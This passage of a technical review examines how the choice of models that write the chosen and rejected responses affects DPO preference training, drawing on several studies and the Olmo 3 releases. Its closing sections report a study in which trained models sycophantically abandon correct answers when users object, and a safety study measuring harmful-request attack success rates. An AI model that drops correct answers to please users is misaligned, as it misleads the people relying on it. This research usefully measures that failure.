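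The formula also shows how a student can overtake the model that wrote the chosen responses. Suppose the rejected responses come from the reference model. If β is 1, the best solution is to copy the source of the chosen responses, but a lower β can give a better result. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often, and the chosen responses give the better one 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the best solution gives the better answer about 98% of the time, although real training stops well short of this solution.

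Pan and colleagues also analyse training in which the student keeps generating new rejected responses as it learns. Averaged over a model's own random answers, the updates that would make each answer more likely cancel out, because the probabilities must still add up to one. Fresh, unfiltered self-rejects therefore give almost no consistent push. For small β, what remains is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

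$$\nabla L \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\left[-\mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. In a test of this prediction on UltraFeedback prompts, the student won 37.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO with rejected responses it had newly generated itself, and 35.8% after further supervised fine-tuning. On GSM8K, it scored 79.7 and 79.5, respectively.

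### Varying one side of the pair at a time

In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and averaged the results of three runs. In one set of trials the chosen response was always the best of the five, and in the other the rejected response was always the worst.

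| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| Best | Third | 34.2 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
| Best | Second | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| Second | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| Third | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 56.1 |

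On AlpacaEval 2, changing the chosen response moved the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9, even though the rejected responses varied more in quality. Their average reward ranged over 5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the chosen responses.

The other tests support the claim less well. GSM8K scores varied by 1.8 points whether the chosen or the rejected response was changed. IFEval scores varied by 1.6 points when the chosen response was changed and by 1.4 when the rejected one was. AlpacaEval 2 measures which answers a judge prefers, so it may reward a student for picking up the style of better answers. Style matters less for solving the math problems in GSM8K and following the precise instructions in IFEval.

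Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses and replaced the rejected ones with worse ones to widen the quality gap. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.4 points with one dataset and 0.8 with another.

Two other studies also found a modest role for the rejected response. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of chosen and rejected responses during DPO on UltraFeedback, using the small model Pythia-2.8B. The push towards chosen responses accounted for most of the model's shift to its final answers on new prompts.

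*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning on correct mathematical answers with DPO that also used incorrect ones. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote both kinds. DPO's average score was only 0.21 points higher for a 1.7B student and 0.34 points higher for an 8B student. The incorrect answers came from a model much larger than either student, so the result doesn't show what a weaker model's mistakes would have added.

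### Whether the findings conflict

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the rejected response, as scored by a reward model, while Cai and colleagues varied which model wrote it. In Cai and colleagues' programming data, every rejected response was wrong. A student model can be insensitive to small changes in quality and still learn much more from one model's mistakes than from another's.

Changing the source of rejected responses moved the 14B student's programming score by about 4.5 points, but most of that difference was between self-rejects and all other sources. The student's scores differed by only one point across the four smaller Qwen models used as sources. A developer who has ruled out self-rejects therefore gains little by searching for the best small model.

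Most of the improvement in both studies came from imitating good answers. Imitating GPT-4o raised the 14B student from 50.4 to 60.2, and DPO with the best smaller Qwen source added 2.4 points. The other students gained 5.4 to 7.7 points from imitation and 2.3 to 2.9 from DPO. These figures fit the view that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, but Cai and colleagues could not test it because they never varied those responses.

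Pan and colleagues predict that rejects from the fine-tuned student itself should work about as well as more imitation. The results for these rejects look harder to reconcile with the prediction. They did worse than imitation by 3.6 points at 7B, 2.7 at 14B and 1.4 at 32B, and only the 72B student matched the prediction.

But the prediction assumes fresh, unfiltered answers, while Cai and colleagues generated theirs once and kept only the wrong ones. Filtering should have helped at first, because if the updates for all of a model's answers cancel out, pushing it away from its wrong answers also pushes it towards its right ones. The harm may have come later in training, when the student had changed but DPO kept pushing down the same answers. Nobody has tested this by regenerating the wrong answers during training.

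### Where smaller models may not be the better source

The advantage of smaller models depends on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Without that check, many rejected responses would have been correct. The original Qwen 7B solved 48% of the new programming problems. If the training problems were about as hard, labelling all its answers as rejected would have taught larger students to avoid correct programs almost half the time. These experiments therefore support using small models as a source of verified mistakes, but they don't show that developers can rely on the source label alone.

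The chosen responses also came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are much stronger than the students. In Geng and colleagues' best pairs, the chosen responses came from a 3B model, and self-rejects might behave differently when paired with weaker chosen responses like these. All the students were Qwen2.5 models, although Llama models generated some of the rejected responses.

For general conversation, some evidence supports using the student's own answers. Pan and colleagues took pairs with the best chosen responses and replaced one answer with the student's own in 10% of them. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger change than they had found across all four levels of rejected quality. They describe the new answers as rejected responses, but their written procedure makes the student's answer the chosen one whenever it scores higher, so the gain may not come from changing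 the rejected responses. In safety experiments, data that the student generates itself has also tended to work better.

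## Tests of whether students learn the source instead of the quality

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, a student can lower the DPO loss just by learning to tell the two models apart. It might copy the first model's headings and sentence length without getting better at the task. The bold-section experiment showed that a student can learn a pure difference in style, and RLCD's students picked up stock phrases and longer answers.

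In October 2026, Curci and colleagues tested whether such single-pair data works as well as pooled data. It usually did much worse.

### Seven students and one set of prompts

Curci and colleagues started with the preference data that the Allen Institute had made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a fixed pair of models in the same family, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. They used five pairs: Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, OLMo 2 7B over 1B, and Gemma 2 27B over 9B.

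They trained seven students, each for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs. The last three columns show the change in average score.

| Student | Score before DPO | Pooled, judge-ranked data | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of the five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | 38.75 | +4.80 | +0.46 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.42 | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 |
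| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 35.98 | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 44.48 | +1.14 | −2.99 | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43.93 | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 |
| Aya-23-8B | 37.50 | +1.77 | +0.76 | – |

The scores for OLMo2-1B-SFT cover four benchmarks and the others cover seven. Pooled data produced larger gains than single-pair data in 25 of the 27 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Mistral, which gained 0.80 points from the Gemma pair and 0.53 from the larger OLMo pair, compared with 0.52 from the pooled data. A poor match between prompts and student can't explain the overall result, because the Allen Institute had chosen the prompts for OLMo2-1B-SFT and single-pair data failed with that model too.

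Much of the difference came from IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 13.67 points on it with pooled data and lost an average of 0.05 with a single pair. On the other six benchmarks, it gained an average of 0.8 points with pooled data and 0.2 with a single pair.

Besides the number of models, this comparison changed how the chosen responses were selected. A judge picked a good response to each prompt in the pooled data, whereas the single-pair data used whatever the larger model wrote. If the quality of the chosen response matters most, as Pan and colleagues argue, better chosen responses could account for part of the lead.

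### Easy pairs that taught little

Curci and colleagues looked for shortcuts by tracking reward accuracy, the share of pairs on which the student's reward margin is positive. Accuracy was about 27% higher on the single-pair data than on the other kind, and the margins were wider, but students trained on the single-pair data improved less on the benchmarks.

One would expect that pattern if students were learning to recognise the source, but it could have other causes. A judge makes mistakes on close pairs, and inconsistent labels are hard to fit. A 32B model's answers may also be much better than a 0.6B model's, which would make them easier to separate by quality.

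Length is the simplest feature to check. The last column of this table shows the average score change for the four students, other than OLMo2-1B-SFT, that trained on all five pairs.

| Data | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, judge-ranked | 55% | 64 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.1 |
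| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | +1.0 |

Response length reveals the source in the Qwen and Gemma pairs but not in the OLMo pairs. The smaller OLMo pair still did no better than the Gemma pair, and both OLMo pairs did far worse than the pooled data, so removing the length difference is not enough.

Curci and colleagues next trained a classifier on style alone. For each answer to a GSM8K problem, it received 11 features, including bullet points, bold text, numbered lists and the symbols that mark a final answer, but not the answer's length or reasoning. The classifier scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo pair with almost no length difference, and 100% of the time for another pair that the researchers selected as an extreme case. Using two models from one family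 therefore doesn't guarantee a similar style.

Some of these features could also be signs of quality. If a prompt asks for the final answer after a particular symbol, a weaker model may forget the symbol more often. Curci and colleagues reply that a marker required by the task would appear in both responses and so wouldn't help the classifier, but this assumes that the weaker model follows the instruction. They don't report a classifier score for the pooled data, so it isn't clear how much harder those responses were to separate.

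The classifier shows only that a shortcut was available. Checking whether the students used it requires looking at their outputs after training.

### A student that learned to use emojis

Huang and Goyal compared two ways of labelling the same responses. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one dataset, Gemma's answer was always the chosen response. In the other, a reward model judged which answer was better, and it picked Gemma's about 70% of the time.

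Huang and Goyal listed the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's answers after it trained on the source labels. Five were parts of emojis, and most of the others were formatting symbols for bold text and bullet points. Many of these tokens were also more common in Gemma's answers than in Mistral's, so the student had learned to imitate the style of the preferred source.

The student's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 12.6% to 13.3% with source labels and to 14.1% with the reward model's labels. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 23.3% to 18.6% with source labels, but only to 22.2% with the reward model's.

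The results for the other two students were mostly similar. A Gemma-2B student, trained on answers from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, went from 16.1% on AlpacaEval to 16.8% with source labels and 22.4% with reward-model labels. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, the paper gives two different AlpacaEval scores with source labels, 10.3% and 17.8%, but both are below the 20.0% it reached with reward-model labels. On Arena-Hard, another test of general helpfulness, this student scored slightly higher with source labels (14.9%) than with reward-model labels (13.6%).

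Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between pairs of responses. In the training data, 36% of these differences were real improvements under source labels, compared with 40% under reward-model labels. When they compared LLaMA-2's answers before and after training, 19% of the differences were improvements with source labels and 29% with reward-model labels, so the gap grew from 4 percentage points to 10.

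Changing the labels made the source a less reliable guide to the label and probably also corrected many mistakes. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses doubled, but this gap was measured with the same reward model that had assigned the labels.

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen 2.5 pairs, which made the source less predictive of which response was preferred, but the new labels brought no overall benefit. If recognising the source had been seriously harming the students, the new labels should have helped. Gemma and Mistral come from different families, so their styles may differ more than those of two Qwen models.

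### Why the earlier trials succeeded

The Tülu students gained as much from a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models as from pooled data, so single-pair data doesn't always fail. The two groups' results disagree most clearly for the two OLMo students, one trained by each group. The table shows these students' average change on the four kinds of test both groups used: instruction following, truthfulness, school mathematics and harder mathematics.

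| Preference data | OLMo-2-7B-SFT, Geng and colleagues | OLMo2-1B-SFT, Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, judge-ranked | +7.0 | +4.8 |
| Single pair | +6.1 | −0.1 |

The choice of benchmarks can't explain this result, since all four scores rose for the 7B student. The loss probably doesn't explain it either, because both groups divided the log-probabilities by response length and used similar values of β.

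One important difference is how good the rejected model was compared with the student. Geng and colleagues took rejected responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which performed well below the Tülu student on average. OLMo2-1B-SFT scored 51.9% on GSM8K, well below two of the models whose answers it learned to avoid, OLMo 2 1B Instruct (67.5%) and Gemma 2 9B (79.5%). OLMo 2 1B Instruct is also the finished version of the student, so training against its answers may have pushed the student away from the improvements that further training had produced.

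The results for OLMo2-1B-SFT fit this explanation. All three pairs with OLMo or Gemma as the rejected model lowered its average score by 0.44 to 0.88 points, while both pairs with Qwen3-0.6B raised it slightly. Rejecting answers from much stronger models had sometimes harmed Geng and colleagues' student too. But the other four students made small gains from those three pairs, so this can't be the whole explanation.

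Tuning may also have affected the results. A learning rate that worked for pooled data often caused large losses with single-pair data, so Curci and colleagues tried rates as low as a hundredth of it. This avoided unfairly penalising the single-pair data, but a very low rate leaves a student almost unchanged. Mistral's scores on four of the seven benchmarks were identical before and after training on the Qwen3 32B pairs. Some of the near-zero averages may therefore come from students that had barely learned anything.

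The groups also prepared their data differently. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that reached the length limit, while the Tülu pairs included small-model answers that repeated themselves until they were cut off. Students could have learned from those answers to avoid repetition. The 7B OLMo student was trained on more prompts, with responses from an older generation of Qwen models. Curci and colleagues did not try the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pair, which would have been the most direct check.

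Other single-pair trials succeeded on reasoning tasks, including those in *Decomposing the Delta*. In Cai and colleagues' programming data, a response's source perfectly predicted its label, yet students still improved. Gibberish, which should be even easier to recognise, added little. However, automatic tests had confirmed every label in that data, and a reliable difference in quality may limit the harm from using the source as a shortcut.

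### Adding generators without a judge

If a fixed pair of models creates the shortcut, using more models should weaken it. This prediction follows from Curci and colleagues' mathematical propositions, and they tested it with their judge-free pools of seven and nine models. This table averages the results of four students.

| Preference data | Change on IFEval | Average change on the other six benchmarks | Average change on all seven |
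|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair, average of five | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Smaller pool, no judge | +2.7 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Larger pool, no judge | +6.6 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Original pool with judge | +9.5 | +1.4 | +2.5 |

The larger pool closed a little over a quarter of the gap between single-pair data and the original data. Almost all of that gain came from IFEval. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat improved by 9.1 points on IFEval but lost 3.1 on GSM8K and 2.7 on MBPP, a programming test.

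The gain on IFEval may come from a deliberate gap in instruction following within the larger pool rather than from diversity. The researchers sorted that pool into its three tiers partly by IFEval scores, which were between 71% and 77% in the top tier and between 16% and 47% in the bottom one. But they also ranked the models on GSM8K and MBPP, and similar gaps there did not produce consistent gains.

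Mistral-7B-Instruct was the only student whose average did not improve with the larger pool. It was also one of the middle-tier models, so some of its training pairs contained its own answers, sometimes as the chosen response. Many of the other chosen responses came from models about as good as it was.

Pooling without a judge seems to be a partial remedy at best. It is also less simple than using single-pair data, because a developer needs benchmark scores for every model.

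### Worse results in safety training

Source labels did especially badly in a study of safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six students with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave each student supervised fine-tuning on general and safety data, then DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety prompts, changing only the source of the pairs.

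The researchers then gave each student 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Label based on | Average attack success rate | Range across students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from an existing dataset | Student's answer | Source | 57% | 31–69% |
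| Larger open model's answer | Student's answer | Source | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer | Student's answer | Source | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best answer from six similar models | Worst answer from the same models | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Preferred answer in the existing dataset | Other answer in that dataset | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best answer from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst answer from the same models | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
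| Student's best answer | Student's worst answer | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

For every student, training on its own best and worst answers gave the safest result. The three datasets with source labels all did much worse than the rest. The pattern was the same with harmful prompts from a different dataset.

This is compatible with Curci and colleagues' finding that using more models helped. The "single-model" data in Wang and colleagues' study came from one model that wrote both responses, so students could not predict the label from the source. In both studies, students did worst when one source always supplied the chosen response and another always supplied the rejected one.

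Wang and colleagues measured how easily a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses. The classifier separated them almost perfectly when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the student wrote the rejected ones. The student's own best and worst answers overlapped much more.

Training followed the same pattern. With GPT-4o's answers, the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps. By then each pair had almost no weight in the gradient, so further training could teach the student little else. The student could have learned to distinguish GPT-4o's wording from its own before it learned to refuse harmful requests.

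Across all six students, attack success rates were lowest when the responses were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that very similar responses contain too little information about safety, or have inconsistent labels. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this pattern can't establish how separable a new dataset should be.

The labels may matter as much as the sources. Every dataset that led to a high attack success rate had its responses labeled by source, with no check of which response was safer. If a student refused a request, its refusal became the rejected response, and DPO would have made refusals less likely. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model labels the GPT-4o and student answers. Safety results for that version would help separate the effects of labels and sources, but it is missing from their full table of safety results. The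 table also has no attack success rates from before DPO, so it isn't clear whether labeling by source made students less safe or failed to make them safer.

General benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Each student's average over five tests varied by no more than two points between data sources. But those results came from separate training runs on general prompts, so they do not describe the students that did badly on safety. The tests are also unlikely to show how a model responds to a harmful request, because they mostly use multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge and commonsense reasoning.

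These averages include both losses and gains on individual tests. When Mistral-7B-v0.3 trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own, it scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 43% when it trained only on its own answers. On TruthfulQA, it scored 50% compared with 39%.

### Removing the obvious differences

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of removing shortcuts from the pairs with human-preferred answers. Without any changes, the attack success rate was 51%.

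| Change to the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Same average length for chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Stray formatting removed | 60% |
| Only pairs in which both responses are equally relevant | 53% |

With only 100 requests, all these changes could be due to chance, but none of the three methods came close to solving the problem. Matching the average length doesn't match the lengths within each pair. The researchers also removed only one difference at a time, so a student could still use the others. The same weakness would limit any filter based on length alone, such as the one Olmo 3's developers used.

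Huang and Goyal controlled the overall difference between the responses instead of listing individual features. They gave each pair a score called the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here r_c and r_r are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, e is the edit distance (the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other), and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair gets a high score if one response is clearly better but the two are otherwise similar.

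They applied this to several answers per prompt from each of two models and kept the highest-scoring pair. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Student | One answer from each model | Pair with the largest reward gap | Pair with the highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 14.1 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 22.4 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 20.0 | 21.7 | 24.5 |

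Keeping the responses similar added 0.6 to 2.8 points over using a large reward gap alone. Similarity was not enough without a difference in quality. When LLaMA-2 trained on pairs of its own answers, picking the most similar pairs regardless of reward gap lowered its win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%.

This method needs a reward model to score every answer. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) still labeled responses by source but made the two responses in each pair similar from the start. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the student, answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo improved each answer with as few changes as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

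As a control, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses from scratch. The chosen and rejected responses then shared 24% of their tokens, compared with 43% when the chosen responses were revisions. The source predicted the label equally well in both datasets because GPT-4-turbo supplied every chosen response.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared four datasets, and the revisions gave the best results. The best student gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions, though it was trained with a modified DPO loss. In the same study, training on high-quality answers could make a student worse if the two responses in a pair differed in too many uncontrolled ways. A perfect source label therefore does less harm when the responses differ in little besides quality.

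Revising every answer with a stronger model gives up much of the saving that makes source labels attractive. As future work, Geng and colleagues suggest adding targeted errors to existing answers instead. This would also keep the two responses similar, and the model adding the errors would not have to be better than the student.

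## What happened when released models were trained this way

The best-documented models trained with a weaker model's responses as the rejected ones are the Olmo 3 family, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described in December 2025. Ai2 published the preference data and a copy of the model after each stage of training, so outside researchers could test the effect of each stage. Preference training raised most benchmark scores. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) found that it also made one of the models more than twice as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

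### Olmo 3's preference data

Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, while Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning first. The Instruct model's preference data contains about 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, the developers applied the simplest form of the delta learning hypothesis, labeling every response from Qwen3-32B as chosen and every one from Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models.

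The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations. In half of them, a model added follow-up requests to a single prompt. In the other half, the developers placed related questions or paraphrases before the prompt. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the final reply, so the preference label applies only to that reply. GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reply, and GPT-3.5 or Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one.

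The developers first tried to update the judged data they had used for OLMo 2 with a newer judge and more capable generators. *Olmo 3* reports how a 7B development model performed with each kind of data. The average covers nine benchmarks, four of which appear here.

| Preference data | Average | BigBenchHard | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
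| OLMo 2's data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer judge and generators | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

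Using better models to generate the responses did not raise the average score. The developers think that nearly all the models in the new pool were so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed in quality. That explanation must be incomplete, because the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 12 points while six of the other scores fell. Evidently, the pairs still trained the student to write responses that a judge of general helpfulness rates more highly.

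The developers then deliberately made the rejected responses worse by including responses from weak models in every set of candidates and rejecting the lowest-scoring one. Each step raised the average score by about one point. A one-point gain could be chance, but both steps raised the score, and together they put the judged data ahead of OLMo 2's.

The single-pair data from Qwen raised mathematics scores much more than the judged data did, but it lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points. Curci and colleagues later found that pooled data also had its largest advantage over single-pair data on IFEval. Combining the Qwen pairs with the judged data kept the gains in mathematics and almost restored the IFEval score. The combined data led the Qwen pairs by an average of 2.8 points across nine benchmarks. More than two thirds of that lead came from BigBenchHard, where the score rose to 66.9, and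 the lead on the other eight benchmarks averaged one point.

In the released 7B Instruct model, preference training raised the MATH score from 65.1 to 79.6 and the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.8 to 43.3. Ai2's overall safety score barely changed at 7B (89.5 to 89.9), but at 32B it fell from 92.1 to 88.9.

### How many pairs, and how long

With the Qwen pairs, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, rose until the dataset reached about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. The AIME 2024 score was still rising when the other two began to drop. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs, just as they tuned the learning rate, and chose a compromise between tasks.

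The subject of the prompts was also a poor predictor of what the student would learn. When the developers added more programming prompts, programming scores went down. A programming prompt helps only if the two models' answers differ in a useful way.

In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Using a judge barely reduced this figure, to 538 tokens, so the developers dealt with length separately. For general chat and multi-turn conversations, they kept only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. They left longer chosen responses in other subjects because extra length helps a model reason.

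This filter lowered some benchmark scores, especially in mathematics, but the developers preferred the shorter answers when they read them. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model that had started with shorter answers scored higher than the one that had not. The developers suggest this was because reinforcement learning capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model could do more within that limit.

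Geng and Lambert mention two other side effects. Some development models identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Others did better on hallucination tests but seemed to make more things up in ordinary use, which the team traced to the length bias.

### The reasoning model

For Olmo 3 Think, the developers labeled responses as chosen or rejected only by which model wrote them. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, both including their reasoning. The developers had little choice, because too few open models showed their reasoning to make up a varied pool. They removed chosen responses that covered unwanted topics or in which the model named itself, but left the rejected responses unfiltered because extra faults in them might add useful contrast.

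They compared preference training with further imitation of the chosen responses, again on a 7B development model. The average covers ten benchmarks.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Student before preference training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Student after imitating Qwen3-32B | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
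| Student after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Imitation lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven. The developers suspect that Qwen3-32B's responses were worse than the ones the student had already learned from. Qwen3-32B still scored 13 points above the student on average, so this isn't a case of two weak models improving a stronger one. The result shows that pairing Qwen3-32B's responses with the 0.6B model's made them useful for training when imitating them no longer helped.

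The gain from DPO persisted after reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model averaged 74.1 if it had first been trained with DPO and 71.9 if it had not. DPO alone reached 72.7. Each figure comes from a single run. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, so the model had not merely become more consistent on problems it could already solve.

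### Other releases that used the same pairs

Hugging Face had already used the same two models to train *SmolLM3* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning. For its reasoning mode, the developers generated chosen responses with Qwen3-32B and rejected responses with Qwen3-0.6B. For the other mode, they used the Tülu 3 data. They trained on both datasets with anchored preference optimization (APO), the modified DPO loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced.

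SmolLM3's scores improved in mathematics, science, programming, chat and several other areas, but fell on tests with very long inputs. Hugging Face attributes most of the drop to an earlier training stage, though the preference data also contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. The developers fixed the drop by blending the trained model with an earlier version at a ratio of nine to one. SmolLM3 shows that the method was practical, but how much it contributed is unknown because the developers did not test the Qwen pairs separately from the Tülu 3 data.

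The method was still in use in September 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the chip company AMD trained on the preference data from Olmo 3 Think. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts, called experts. During earlier training, two mechanisms had spread the work evenly among the experts. When Liu and colleagues left them on during DPO, the model's score fell below where it started. It improved only after they switched both off, so data that works for one kind of network may need different settings in another.

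### Giving up a correct answer

Blank and colleagues, at Stanford and Columbia, looked for sycophantic agreement, a side effect that these benchmarks don't measure. A sycophantic model tends to drop a correct answer to agree with the user.

In their two-turn test, the model first answers a factual multiple-choice question from MMLU. The user then objects without offering another answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or saying that an expert disagrees. A switch to a wrong answer counts as sycophantic. The researchers used 1,000 questions and 11 objections, and averaged the results.

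The comparison covered 49 models and training versions, and used only questions that all 49 had answered correctly at first. Just 7% of MMLU's questions qualified, so the test covers fairly easy facts. The rate also depends heavily on how the objection is worded, ranging from 0% to 92% for the 7B Instruct model after DPO.

The table shows that model's results at each stage. The last column comes from six further objections in which the user named a specific wrong answer.

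| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Gave up a correct answer | Gave it up when the user named a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |

The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning did not bring it down. Most of the rise came from the Qwen pairs. Training on them alone increased the rate more than training on the full data did, while training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase.

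The paper gives two figures for the Qwen pairs, 35% in the text and 38.1% in a table. The separate results for the 11 objections average 38.1%, so the table is probably right. Both are above the released DPO version's 31.6%.

The last column shows that, even before DPO, the model nearly always gave in when the user insisted on a particular wrong answer. Preference training therefore extended this existing tendency to vaguer objections, which the model had previously resisted.

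### Different pairs of generators

Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers on the main test, while Qwen3-0.6B abandoned only 0.6%. To check whether the student had learned this difference, Blank and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the same prompts. They also trained 15 more students on different pairs, each time with both generators from one family.

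They predicted each student's rate from the logarithm of the ratio between its generators' rates, ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C belongs to the model that wrote the chosen responses and s_R to the one that wrote the rejected responses. This follows from how DPO works. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

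which measures how much likelier the first model is to write a response y than the second. A habit that is 22 times as common in the chosen model as in the rejected one would then earn a large reward. The argument has a gap, though. It describes responses like those in the training data, and the data contains no arguments over facts. It doesn't explain why the student should extend the reward to a situation it never saw.

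The log-ratio nevertheless predicted the students' rates well, accounting for 76% of the variation (R² = 0.76). Based on the published figures, a student's rate rises by about four points each time the ratio between its generators doubles.

Six pairs of generators appear in both directions, with the same responses and opposite labels. Each model's own rate is in brackets.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Student's rate, larger preferred | Student's rate, smaller preferred |
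|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 28.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% | 6.6% |
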